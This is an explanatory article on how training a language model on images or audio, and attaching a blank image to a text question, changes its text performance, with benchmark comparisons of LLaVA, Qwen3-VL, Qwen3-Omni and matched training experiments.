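# How adding images or audio to a language model affects its judgment on text

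## How images enter a language model, and two ways text judgment can suffer

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A multimodal model also takes in images, sound or both, and usually answers in text. Developers commonly make one by training an existing language model further on images or audio. The same network can then answer questions about photographs and do ordinary text tasks, such as arithmetic or grading another model's essay.

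This arrangement can hurt the model's judgment on text in two ways. The extra training changes the network, which may make it worse at text. Separately, an irrelevant image sent with a question, such as a blank page, may change the answer. A careless test measures both effects at once, which makes them easy to confuse, and fixing one may not fix the other.

### From pixels to tokens

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also accepts images. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) described a simple design that many later VLMs follow. In its model, LLaVA, an image encoder called CLIP turns an image *X* into a grid of vectors (lists of numbers), *Z* = *g*(*X*), with one vector for each patch of the image. A projector, here a single matrix *W*, converts each vector to the length that the language model uses for words, giving *H* = *W* · *Z*. These converted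 vectors, called image tokens, go into the input sequence as if they were words. The language model, called the backbone, then processes them together with the words of the question. LLaVA's backbone is Vicuna.

In the models that Keh, Mercat and colleagues (2025) trained for *Should VLMs Be Pre-trained with Image Data?*, every image becomes 729 tokens in a training sequence of 1,024, which leaves fewer than 300 for text. Even a white canvas takes up 729 tokens, because the encoder produces vectors for blank patches too. Inside the backbone, each token draws on the tokens before it in proportions (attention weights) that add up to one, so any weight given to the image leaves less for the text. It would therefore not be surprising if a blank image changed some answers, but how many it changes has to be measured.

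Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. In the first, they adjusted only the matrix *W*, using 595,000 images with captions. This stage can't affect how the model handles text alone, because the weights of its language model, Vicuna, didn't change. In the second stage, called visual instruction tuning, they adjusted both *W* and Vicuna, using 158,000 examples of instructions and answers about images. A text-only version of GPT-4 had written these examples from captions and object coordinates. LLaVA keeps no copy of the original Vicuna, so it also uses the altered weights to answer questions without images.

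Training a language model on images could cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an earlier skill when a network trains on new data. In a small experiment in *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhai, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained an image classifier on half of the categories in a dataset, then on only the other half. Accuracy on the first half quickly fell to zero. A VLM is unlikely to lose its English this completely, because image instructions and answers are in English and exercise much of the old skill. But it can lose some of its ability with text, which Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2024) call text-only forgetting in *WINGS*. In *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation*, Choi, Kim and Kim (2026) trace part of this loss to damaged attention sinks, early positions in the input that absorb much of the attention.

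Developers differ in how far they guard against it. According to Keh and colleagues, DeepSeek-VL's training mix was 70% text while images were being added, whereas PaliGemma's included no pure text at that stage. Models described as "trained further on images" can therefore differ considerably in how their underlying language models were trained.

### Frozen backbones, and models with no text-only past

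The surest way to protect a language model's judgment on text is to leave its original weights unchanged. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) connected an image encoder to GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion parameters, by training only a projector of about 50 million parameters. An older variant, used in *Flamingo* (2022), inserts new layers between the language model's frozen layers. These new layers bring image information into the text positions through cross-attention, so the image is not added to the text sequence. Each new layer has a gate that starts closed, so the model's output matches the original's at the start of training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar approach by Meta and lists among its advantages a guarantee that adding vision does not affect performance on text-only tasks.

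The guarantee holds for requests without an image, provided that the system bypasses the added parts. It does not extend to requests that include one. Lee and colleagues discovered this by accident when they trained a projector for GLM-5.2, which normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. In the training conversations, every answer followed an empty reasoning block, and afterwards the combined system tended to skip its reasoning until a round of reinforcement learning restored it. No weight in the language model had changed, so the habit must have come in through the image tokens. On questions with several images, 44.5% of the finished system's responses contained no answer that the grading software could extract, compared with 1.7% for the same questions without the images. Those images were relevant to the questions, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of a blank image,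 but it does show that images can change how a frozen language model behaves.

Freezing the backbone has made models worse at visual tasks, which is why most developers train it as well. Lee and colleagues note that the usual explanation was the limited capacity of a small projector. They set out to re-examine this explanation with a much larger language model.

Native multimodal pretraining avoids the add-on step. *More Than Seeing* (2026) defines it as training a single model from scratch on interleaved multimodal data, so that text and images share the network's capacity throughout. The models in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also have no pretrained image encoder; one layer maps image patches directly to vectors. Keh and colleagues tried something in between, adding images when text pretraining was, for instance, 80% complete. "Forgetting"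 is an awkward word for a native model because it has no earlier text-only version, so the sensible comparison is with a twin trained on text alone. Wu and colleagues trained such twins, but outsiders often have none. Keh and colleagues name Gemini and Pixtral as natively multimodal models whose training procedures are undocumented, and nobody outside the companies can say how images affected the text skills of models like these. Anyone who can send such a model a request can still test how a blank image affects an answer.

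### Three conditions and two effects

Three measurements on the same set of text questions are enough to separate the problems:

- **A:** the reference LLM, a text-only model, receives the questions.
- **B:** the multimodal model receives the same questions, with no image.
- **C:** the multimodal model receives the same questions with a blank image attached.

The training effect is B − A, and the attachment effect is C − B. When the score is accuracy, a negative effect means accuracy fell.

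Suppose there are 1,000 questions and the results are as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Condition | Model | Input | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reference LLM | Text | 700 (70%) |
| B | Multimodal model | Text | 640 (64%) |
| C | Multimodal model | Text and blank image | 610 (61%) |

The training effect is −6 percentage points and the attachment effect is −3. A tester who has only A and C sees a 9-point drop and cannot tell how much each effect contributes. If the tester attributes the whole drop to the blank images, their estimate of the attachment effect is three times too large, and they will expect 70% accuracy after removing the images but get 64%. A tester who instead attributes it all to forgetting may pay for retraining when removing the blank image would recover a third of the loss. The problem is worse when the effects have opposite signs, because they partly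 cancel. If the blank image had raised accuracy from 64% to 67%, A and C would differ by only 3 points, hiding half of the 6-point training loss.

Even C − B can understate the image's effect, because gains and losses cancel. Suppose the blank image turned 80 right answers wrong and 50 wrong answers right. The net change is the same 30 questions, or 3 points, but 130 answers changed in correctness. In *When Silence Matters*, Li, Lin and Lee (2025) count changes in both directions and divide by the number of questions to get what they call the influence rate, which is 13% in this example. Their experiments use silent audio instead of a blank image, but the calculation is the same.

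*Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies that measure all three conditions. On multiple-choice exam and science questions, Vicuna answered 53.87% correctly and the LLaVA model built on it 39.77%, with identical text and matched settings. That is a training effect of about −14 points. Kim and colleagues also filled the empty image slot with substitutes such as all-white or all-black pictures, zeros and random vectors. Most made a negligible difference to LLaVA's results, and some made them worse. In this one rather old 7-billion-parameter model, then, nearly all the damage was already in the weights, but other models may not show the same split.

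The choice of A needs more care than it usually gets. Choi and colleagues compare Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a VLM, with the text model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They call the text model a comparison point and do not assume that the VLM's developers started from that exact checkpoint. Kim and colleagues compare the same VLM with plain Qwen2.5-7B, which has not had instruction training, so their difference mixes the effect of images with the effect of learning to follow instructions. B − A also includes the effects of any reinforcement learning or other further training, which released VLMs have often had. The training effect is therefore a measured difference, and attributing it to the images requires a controlled experiment in which two copies of one model get the same amount of further training, one with images and one without.

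C uses a blank input (a white canvas, or silence for an audio model) because this comes closest to isolating the effect of having any attachment at all. Unrelated photographs are a related but harsher test, since their content can mislead the model. Cai, Li and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of image in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Modality Interference in Multimodal Large Language Models*, attaching either a plain black or white canvas or a real photograph unrelated to the question. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that across 13 models, an unrelated image lowered accuracy by a median of 5.0 points relative to the same model with the image tokens removed, while the median difference for noise was 2.1 points.

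### What "judgment" covers

The most studied part of text judgment is answering and reasoning, which includes exam questions, mathematics, and tasks with strict rules about the form of the output. Choi and colleagues found a VLM shortening the required phrase "My answer is maybe" to "My answer". This error is trivial in conversation, but it is a failure in any system where software has to parse the reply.

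A model's confidence matters as well as its accuracy because, as Kim and colleagues point out, deployed systems use it to decide whether to call a tool, decline to answer or pass the case to a person. A model that is wrong more often does less harm if its confidence falls to match its accuracy, and agreement between the two is called calibration. LLaVA's confidence did not fall to match, and its calibration error was about twice Vicuna's on the same text questions.

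Judgment also includes deciding whether to refuse a request. A rise or fall in refusals means little by itself, because extra refusals are good for dangerous requests and bad for harmless ones, so a test has to report the two separately. Judgment also includes grading the work of others. Judge models compare or score the outputs of other models, reward models turn such scores into a training signal, and overseers check another AI system's outputs or actions for errors or harm. One can run A, B and C on all three, measuring agreement with human graders instead of accuracy, and count how many verdicts change when a blank image is added.

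Two related but separate problems need different tests. The first is that a multimodal model can forget how to classify images. This is the main subject of the paper by Zhai and colleagues, who found that most of the models they tested recognised the contents of pictures less accurately than their own image encoders did. The second is that a visual benchmark can contain questions that need no image, as *MMEvalPro* (2024) documents. This flaw helps explain why GLM-5.2, in tests by Lee and colleagues, scored 63.6% without any pictures on MMMU, a set of exam questions about pictures, and only 71.4% with them.

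## Released multimodal models compared with text-only models

The easiest way to estimate the effect of multimodal training is to download a multimodal model and a related text-only model, give both the same text questions and compare their scores. This tests models that people use, but nobody controlled the differences between them, and images are rarely the only difference.

Several early image-and-text models started from BERT, a 2018 language model that processes text but doesn't hold conversations. In 2021, Taichi Iki and Akiko Aizawa tested five such models on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and found that training on images and text had lowered their scores, with few exceptions.

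### Two backbones, opposite results

Ratzlaff, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning*, studied the same question in three versions of LLaVA, each with about 7 billion parameters. LLaVA-1.5 and one version of LLaVA-1.6 were built on Vicuna, and the other version of LLaVA-1.6 was built on Mistral, a stronger language model. The researchers took the language model out of each version and tested it on eight text benchmarks, using the same prompts that they gave to the original Vicuna or Mistral. The table shows the change from the original, in percentage points.

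| Task | LLaVA-1.5 (Vicuna) | LLaVA-1.6 (Vicuna) | LLaVA-1.6 (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | +8.5 | +9.8 | +5.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | +0.7 | +3.3 | −1.2 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | +3.0 | +1.8 | −4.2 |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | +1.2 | +1.6 | −1.5 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | +0.7 | +1.4 | −3.1 |
| WinoGrande (resolving ambiguous references) | +0.5 | +0.4 | −2.5 |
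| HellaSwag (choosing a likely continuation) | −0.2 | −0.5 | −6.3 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | −3.4 | −3.3 | −6.7 |

The Vicuna models improved on six of the eight tasks, while the Mistral model got worse on seven. The two Vicuna models' scores changed by similar amounts, although LLaVA-1.6 had newer training data and took higher-resolution images. Ratzlaff and colleagues concluded that the choice of backbone matters more than the choice of image data. They also suggested that stronger language models lose more, but with only two backbones this is little more than a guess, and the mathematics scores can also be read another way. Vicuna fell from 20.1% to just under 17%, and Mistral from 39.5% to 32.8%. Mistral lost more percentage points because it started with a higher score, but the net loss in each case was about one in six correct answers.

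The gain on CommonsenseQA is the odd result here. The team sampled 60 questions that a LLaVA model answered correctly and its original language model did not, and judged that 60% depended on something a picture could show, such as where people drive fast. The models may have learned such facts from images, but the team did not do the same count for questions on which the models failed to improve. If most of CommonsenseQA is about visible things, 60% is unremarkable. The gain could also have come from practice at picking short answers, which image instructions provide too.

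These results contrast with the 14-point loss, also relative to Vicuna, that Kim and colleagues measured for a LLaVA model on multiple-choice exam and science questions. The questions differed, and the prompts and scoring may have too, so neither figure should be treated as a measure of LLaVA's general text ability. Ratzlaff and colleagues also reported that blending a small share of Mistral's original weights back into the Mistral-based model recovered most of its losses on text with little harm to its visual skills.

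### Six released pairs on the same tests

The LLaVA models are old, and later developers took more care over text. Choi and colleagues compared six newer VLMs, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, with text-only reference LLMs. They first extracted each VLM's backbone by copying its weights into the matching text-only architecture, including the VLM's own input and output layers for words. On held-out text, the copy gave the same next-token scores as the original. The copy is therefore equivalent to the VLM when a user sends it a question without an image, and the difference between the copy and the reference LLM is the training effect, B − A.

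Both models in a pair then took the same text tests in the same software, in chat format and without worked examples. The main test was IFEval, which has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas or writing a minimum number of words. A response passes only if it follows every instruction in its prompt. The other columns below are GSM8K, EQ-Bench (rating the emotions of characters in a dialogue), GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage). Changes are in percentage points, except for EQ-Bench, which has its own scale.

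| VLM | Reference LLM | IFEval | GSM8K | EQ-Bench | GPQA | MMLU | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | Qwen3-8B | −1.8 | −1.5 | −0.8 | −0.6 | +3.0 | +7.6 |
| Qwen3-VL | Qwen3-8B | −5.4 | −2.1 | −2.4 | −1.9 | +1.6 | +6.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | −7.9 | −11.9 | −8.6 | −8.4 | −2.3 | +0.1 |
| InternVL3 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −8.9 | −12.5 | −10.3 | −7.1 | +3.0 | +4.5 |
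| Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −9.6 | −14.3 | −11.2 | −9.8 | −2.1 | −1.2 |
| Molmo2-O | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | −18.7 | −42.7 | −64.6 | −19.7 | 0.0 | −1.5 |

In the last row, Molmo2-O's 19.7-point drop on GPQA is less certain than the rest. It relies on a reference score from the published Olmo 3 results. When Choi and colleagues ran the reference model themselves, the drop was 10.6 points.

The net change in score understates how many individual results change when a VLM replaces its reference LLM. Qwen2.5-VL's reference LLM passed 390 of the 541 IFEval prompts (72.1%), and the VLM passed 338 (62.5%). This net loss of 52 prompts is the 9.6-point drop in the table. But the VLM failed 91 prompts that the LLM had passed and passed 39 that the LLM had failed, so the outcome changed on 130 prompts, almost a quarter of the test.

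The same counts help separate real losses from noise. InternVL3.5 lost 43 prompts and gained 33. If each changed prompt were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 30% of the time, so its 1.8-point drop may be noise. Qwen3-VL lost 56 and gained 27, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about once in 500 tries. Each of the other four splits is even less likely to occur by chance.

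Choi and colleagues later extended the IFEval comparison to 17 pairs. The VLM scored lower in 16 of them, with a median change of −7.9 points. The largest drop was 22.7 points, for Idefics3-8B compared with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the only gain was 1.7 points, for Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B. This is good evidence that instruction following usually gets worse at some point between the text model and the released VLM, at least among open models of up to about 34 billion parameters. The evidence is weaker for model families in general, because 13 of the 17 reference LLMs are Qwen models.

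The larger set also qualifies the conclusion from LLaVA that the backbone decides most of the outcome. Three of the VLMs have Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as their reference, yet they drop by 8.9, 9.6 and 17.9 points, so what developers do after choosing a language model can evidently double the loss. Choi and colleagues did find that ranking the pairs by the strength of the reference LLM's attention sinks matches their ranking by loss fairly well.

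### Why knowledge tests held up better

In the table of six pairs, the drops in score are mostly on four tasks. Choi and colleagues call these tasks format-sensitive because a program must find a response in the right form before it can award a mark. IFEval tests form directly. In EQ-Bench, the program reads the ratings from a block of scores, and in their versions of GSM8K and GPQA, the model reasons in writing before the program extracts a final answer. Small changes in how a model writes can lower its score on all four.

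Some of the IFEval failures are similarly minor. Of the 91 prompts that Qwen2.5-VL lost, 28 involved punctuation rules, mostly a ban on commas, and 17 involved limits on length. A stray comma doesn't show whether a model understood the question. No single kind of rule accounts for the failures of all the VLMs. LLaVA-OneVision, for example, failed more often on layout, such as required sections or numbers of bullet points, and on rules about capital letters.

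Scores on MMLU and BoolQ held up much better. No multimodal model scored more than 2.3 points below its text-only counterpart on either test, and several scored higher. Choi and colleagues attribute this to facts being stored mainly in parts of the network that depend less on stable attention patterns. The scoring method could also explain it. On both tests, the software picks the possible answer to which the model assigns the highest probability, so the model doesn't have to write anything. Every question therefore yields a valid answer, and a model that has become worse at writing answers loses no marks for it.

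Choi and colleagues offered two replies to this objection. First, three of the pairs lost 7 to 10 points on GPQA, even though it is a multiple-choice test. Second, the two Qwen3-based pairs lost only about 2 points on GSM8K, even though it requires free-form answers. I don't think either reply settles the matter.

 

GPQA offers four options, but this version requires the model to write out its reasoning and an answer for the software to extract, so it shares the suspected weakness. The Qwen3-based pairs lost little on any task, whatever its format. Scoring the same exam questions by both answer probabilities and written answers would distinguish between the two explanations.

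The loss also seems to involve more than format. The GSM8K scores come from the more lenient of two extraction rules, which doesn't require a set phrase before the answer. A missing phrase therefore can't explain why Qwen2.5-VL lost 14.3 points, although a solution that broke off early could. Worse arithmetic or reasoning probably caused some of the drop, but how much is unknown because Choi and colleagues sorted the IFEval failures by type but not the mathematics failures.

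Some models did improve at programming. On MBPP, which tests whether short programs run and produce the right results, Qwen2.5-VL gained 14.2 points and InternVL3 gained 21.4, while LLaVA-OneVision lost 4.4. Gains this large may come from a change in how the models format their code, which would make them as superficial as some of the IFEval losses. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the multimodal models in the five pairs excluding Molmo2-O lost 2.7 points on average, and Qwen2.5-VL lost 7.4. Scores for finding information in long inputs barely changed, except for a 6-point drop in LLaVA-OneVision.

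### A text-only sibling as a check

Any further training might change a model's behavior, with or without images. To check this, Choi and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, a text-only model adapted to very long inputs, with the same reference LLM they had used for Qwen2.5-VL.

| Task | Long-context text model | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.0 | −9.6 |
| GSM8K | +5.5 | −14.3 |
| GPQA | −4.0 | −9.8 |
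| EQ-Bench | −2.2 | −11.2 |

The long-context model kept its score on IFEval and improved at mathematics, so further work on a model of this family need not cause losses like those of Qwen2.5-VL. The comparison can't show that images caused those losses, because the two models differed in both the amount and the kind of training. Choi and colleagues found that the weights used to compute attention had moved roughly four times as far from the reference in the VLM as in the long-context model. A text-only model whose weights had moved as far as the VLM's might also have scored lower. Choi and colleagues also carried out a matched pair of training runs on a smaller model, which is a better test of the cause.

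### What developers report

Developers also publish text scores, and theirs look considerably better. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team mixed text-only data into the training and rebalanced it against the image data to protect the models' language ability. The team then compared the finished VLMs with text-only Qwen3 models on a wide range of text benchmarks. The results depend heavily on which text-only model is used for comparison.

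Qwen3-VL-4B shows most clearly how much the comparison depends on the choice of text-only model. The version that answers without long reasoning beats the original Qwen3-4B on all 17 text benchmarks, but it scores lower on 14 of them than Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a July 2025 update of that text model. On AIME-25, a mathematics competition, Qwen3-VL-4B scores 46.6, compared with 19.1 for the original text model and 47.4 for the updated one. Training on images is unlikely to explain why its score is more than double the original's. The Qwen team also gave its vision-language models new instruction training, trained them on the outputs of stronger models and applied reinforcement learning, so the updated text model is a much fairer comparison.

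The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* states that its largest model, with 235 billion parameters, surpasses its text-only counterpart on most language benchmarks, but this depends on which columns of the report's tables are compared. Against the July 2025 text model, the version without long reasoning scores higher on 5 of 17 benchmarks, and the reasoning version on 3 of 22. Most of the deficits are small, and someone choosing a model for practical work might reasonably ignore them. Without long reasoning, for example, the score falls from 83.0 to 81.8 on MMLU-Pro and from 88.7 to 87.8 on IFEval.

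The Qwen team's Qwen3-Omni accepts sound and video as well as images. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) similarly describes its text ability as on par with that of its text-only counterparts. Both reports use the same 30-billion-parameter text model as a reference, so their results fit in one table. All three models are versions that answer without long reasoning.

| Benchmark | Text-only Qwen3 (July 2025) | Qwen3-VL | Qwen3-Omni |
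|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (corrected exam questions) | 89.3 | 88.4 | 86.6 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 70.4 | 70.4 | 69.6 |
| AIME-25 (competition mathematics) | 61.3 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 90.0 | not reported | 76.0 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 84.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| MultiIF (instructions in several languages) | 67.9 | 66.1 | 64.0 |
| PolyMATH (mathematics in several languages) | 43.1 | 44.3 | 37.9 |
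| Creative Writing v3 | 86.0 | 84.6 | 80.6 |
| WritingBench | 85.5 | 82.6 | 82.6 |
| BFCL-v3 (using software tools) | 65.1 | 66.3 | 64.4 |

The description "on par" is fair for GPQA but hard to defend for ZebraLogic, where Qwen3-Omni scores 14 points below the text-only model. Across the 11 text benchmarks in its report, including a programming test not shown here, Qwen3-Omni beats the text-only model only on AIME-25. The reasoning version leads on just one of 12 benchmarks and trails by 11.3 points on AIME-25 and 9.2 on software tool use. Qwen3-VL stays much closer to the text-only model, with clear gains in mathematics and losses in writing.

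The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* also compares base models, before instruction training. The base version of Qwen3-Omni did about as well as a text-only model trained on the same text with matched computation. It scored higher on 7 text benchmarks, lower on 5 and the same on 1, with 81.7 against 81.2 on MMLU. The gap between the released versions therefore seems to have arisen during later training. Either the images and audio in that training lowered Qwen3-Omni's text performance, or the text-only model received better instruction training, but the published scores aren't enough to determine which.

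### One pair of models, two verdicts

The academic and developer results both cover Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-8B, but they disagree. On IFEval, Choi and colleagues found that the VLM scored 5.4 points lower than the text model (77.8 against 83.2), while the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* shows it scoring 0.7 points higher (83.7 against 83.0). The text model's scores are nearly identical in the two tests, so the difference is almost entirely in the VLM's.

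The difference in scores most likely comes from the test settings. For its smaller models, the Qwen team sampled answers with some randomness, applied a strong penalty for reusing words and allowed up to 32,768 tokens, a limit that would rarely cut an answer short. Among the prompts on which their VLMs lost, Choi and colleagues mention a 1,200-word essay that broke off early, so a tighter limit may account for part of the difference. A developer also has an incentive to find the settings that suit its own model, and a user who runs the model with other settings may get a score closer to the lower one.

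The disagreement is far larger on GPQA, with a drop of 1.9 points in one case and a rise of 22.6 in the other. The Qwen team's tables suggest a possible reason. Qwen3-8B scores 39.3 when it answers directly and 62.0 when it reasons at length first. Qwen3-VL-8B scores 61.9 without long reasoning, which puts it 22.6 points ahead of its text-only relative or 0.1 behind, depending on which Qwen3-8B mode it is compared with.

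The two sources agree much better when the reference model is from the same generation as the VLM. Choi and colleagues compared Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B with the July 2025 text model and found a gain of 1.7 points on IFEval. The Qwen team reported a gain of 1.1 points for the same pair. So at least one released VLM follows written instructions as well as a closely matched text model in both developer and outside tests.

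Comparing a VLM with a mismatched text-only model can distort results in either direction. Choi and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-2B scored 27.5 points higher than Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, almost certainly more because of new instruction training than because of images. The mismatch probably makes MolmoE-1B look worse. Its developers started from a base model without instruction training, but Choi and colleagues compared it with the instruction-trained version of that model. Its 9.4-point deficit on IFEval therefore includes any advantage the text-only model gained from instruction training that MolmoE-1B never had.

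Natively multimodal models are even harder to compare in this way because they often have no text-only counterpart. An older text model from the same company would probably differ in size, data and training method as well as in whether it was trained on images.

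## Training experiments that isolate the effect of images

Further training on text alone can damage a model's text skills, so released models can't show how much of a drop in text performance comes from images. Matched experiments train one copy of a model with images and another on text alone. The gap between the two copies estimates the effect of the images, and the text-only copy's own drop shows how much damage would probably have happened anyway.

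### Two copies of a 3-billion-parameter model

Choi and colleagues ran this experiment with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They tuned one copy on LLaVA's image instructions and the other on Tülu, a general collection of text instructions, with the same batch size, learning rate and number of steps. The table shows each copy's IFEval score, in percent.

| Training steps | Image-trained copy | Text-trained copy | Gap |
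|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 36.8 | 53.1 | 16.3 |
| 3,000 | 34.2 | 55.3 | 21.1 |
| 5,000 | 39.7 | 54.3 | 14.6 |
| 7,000 | 42.3 | 55.3 | 13.0 |
| 10,000 | 43.6 | 55.8 | 12.2 |

By the end of training, the image-trained copy had lost 16.3 points and the text-trained copy had lost 4.1. The 12.2-point difference is a better estimate of the effect of images than the image-trained copy's full drop, because training on text alone also lowered the score. That difference is far larger than the fluctuations of about 4 points in the text-trained copy's score after the first 1,000 steps.

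The estimate depends on when training stops. The image-trained copy lost 23 points on IFEval in its first 1,000 steps, fell a little further and then recovered by more than 9 points. Over the same period, its accuracy on SEEDBench, a set of questions about images, rose from 60.1% to 64.8%. So the model could get better at images without losing more and more text ability. Its attention sink weakened mostly after the worst of the IFEval loss.

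The two copies were trained on different text as well as different kinds of input. Tülu's general instructions may prepare a model better for IFEval than LLaVA's questions about pictures, which often call for short answers. If so, some of the 12.2 points come from LLaVA's text rather than its images. Training a third copy on the LLaVA conversations with the pictures blanked out would separate the two effects.

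### Base models and instruction-tuned models

The effect also depends on the starting model. In *Improving Multimodal Large Language Models Using Continual Learning*, an early study of the problem, Srivastava, Harun and colleagues (2024) used the LLaVA-1.5 recipe to turn nine language models, with between 160 million and 7 billion parameters, into VLMs. They tested each model before and after on four language-understanding tasks and on LAMBADA, a passage-completion task. Five models got worse overall and four improved. The losses were mostly on LAMBADA, where scores fell by an average of 5.3 points. Average scores on the understanding tasks hardly changed.

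Srivastava and colleagues concluded from two pairs of models that instruction-tuned models forget less than base models. The scores below are harmonic means, a kind of average that gives extra weight to a model's weakest results.

| Starting model | Before image training | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B, base | 47.7 | 45.5 | −2.2 |
| Pythia 1.4B, instruction-tuned | 40.2 | 41.4 | +1.2 |
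| LLaMA 2 7B, base | 64.4 | 66.2 | +1.8 |
| Vicuna 7B, instruction-tuned LLaMA 2 | 64.1 | 64.4 | +0.4 |

The Pythia pair fits the conclusion, but the LLaMA pair doesn't, because both LLaMA versions improved and the base version improved more. Even after its loss, the Pythia base model was still 4 points ahead, so a developer who chose the instruction-tuned model because it forgets less would have ended up with the weaker model. In both pairs, the instruction-tuned version changed less than the base version.

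Srivastava and colleagues suggest that image instructions resemble the text instructions an instruction-tuned model has already seen, so the new training is less of a shift. This is plausible, but a base model also learns to follow instructions from LLaVA's data. The comparison did not include a base model tuned on text instructions alone, so it cannot separate that effect from the effect of the images.

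### Training on text and images from the start

In native multimodal pretraining, the question is whether images interfere with learning language, rather than whether they damage a skill the model already has.

Wu and colleagues trained mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The models came in six sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters. At each size, they trained four models on 250 billion text tokens plus 0, 25, 50 or 75 billion multimodal tokens. The multimodal tokens came from captioned web images and documents that mix text and pictures, and they include both the image patches and the accompanying words. All the models were trained to predict only words, not image patches.

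The table shows each model's average score on 16 text benchmarks covering general knowledge, programming, mathematics, reasoning and common sense.

| Active parameters | Text only | +25B multimodal | +50B multimodal | +75B multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71M | 22.8 | 22.6 | 22.8 | 22.3 |
| 128M | 25.0 | 24.3 | 24.7 | 24.7 |
| 340M | 30.4 | 30.6 | 30.6 | 30.2 |
| 590M | 33.6 | 34.0 | 34.5 | 34.3 |
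| 874M | 37.3 | 36.9 | 37.7 | 36.7 |
| 3B | 44.8 | 45.5 | 45.2 | 46.0 |

No model trained with images scored more than 0.7 points below its text-only counterpart, and at 3 billion parameters all three scored slightly higher. Any losses were much smaller than the 12-point gap in the tuning experiment and the losses that many released VLMs show.

One of the 16 benchmarks is SpatialEval, which includes questions about mazes and maps described entirely in words. On this test, the 3-billion-parameter model with the most image data scored 41.4%, compared with 36.0% for its text-only counterpart. Wu and colleagues say the spatial advantage grows with model size, but the SpatialEval differences in their tables don't rise steadily from the smallest model to the largest: −0.3, +2.3, +6.0, +9.1, +0.4 and +5.5 points. The largest text-only model also dropped from 40.3% to 36.0% between its last two checkpoints,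 so the image-trained model's final lead may be partly luck.

### Why there is no loss at equal text but a cost at equal compute

All these models were trained on the same amount of text, but with different amounts of computation. A common approximation for training compute is *C* = 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of active parameters and *D* the number of tokens. Adding 75 billion tokens to 250 billion therefore raises the compute for a model of a given size by 30%. A developer with a fixed compute budget would have to offset those tokens by using less text or a smaller model.

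Wu and colleagues estimated how much total compute a model trained on a mixture needs to predict text as well as a text-only model. Let *r* be the ratio of multimodal tokens to text tokens, and let *T* be the compute spent on text. They fitted the lowest text loss (prediction error) at each budget with the formula

*L* = *E* + (*K*(*r*) / *T*)ᵝ

*E* and *β* are the same for every mixture, while *K*(*r*) varies with the share of multimodal data. Suppose a text-only model has a budget *C*₀. A mixed model reaches the same loss when *K*(*r*) / *T* equals *K*(0) / *C*₀, which gives

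*T* = *Γ* × *C*₀, where *Γ* = *K*(*r*) / *K*(0)

For each unit of compute spent on text, another *r* units go to multimodal data, so the total compute required is (1 + *r*) × *Γ* × *C*₀.

| Multimodal-to-text ratio *r* | *Γ* | Extra compute needed to match text-only loss | Extra compute if all the text stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.952 | 4.7% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 0.915 | 9.8% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 0.899 | 16.9% | 30% |

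If the text-only model in the last row uses 100 units of training compute, a mixed model needs 89.9 units of text training and 27.0 units of multimodal training to match it, or 116.9 in total. A developer who keeps all the text and adds the images uses 130 units, which is more than enough, so the mixed model predicts text no worse than a text-only model trained on the same text. A developer with only 100 units can use just 76.9 of them on text, which is less than the 89.9 required. At equal compute, the mixed model therefore predicts text only about as well as a text-only model trained with 86 units.

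This disadvantage looks small on benchmarks. After each 3-billion-parameter model had processed 250 billion tokens of any kind, average scores were 44.8 for text only and 44.5, 44.1 and 44.4 for the three mixtures, in order of increasing image data. The model with the most image data scored less than half a point below the text-only model, although it had trained on only about 192 billion text tokens, 23% fewer.

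The percentages depend on the assumption that *E* and *β* don't change with the mixture, and the experiments stop at a ratio of 0.3. The formula also applies to the best model size for each budget, so a model of fixed size may not recover its text loss after 16.9% more training.

### The pictures or the words around them

*Γ* is below 1 in every row, so the multimodal data must have replaced some of the text training. But that data contains both words and images, and either could have helped. *More Than Seeing*, a follow-up from some of the same researchers, describes an experiment that separates their effects. At each of the six sizes, the team trained two models on the same text in the same order, with a multimodal-to-text ratio of 0.3. One model received the image patches, while the other received a single meaningless padding vector in place of every patch, so its sequences had the same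 length and words but no visual content.

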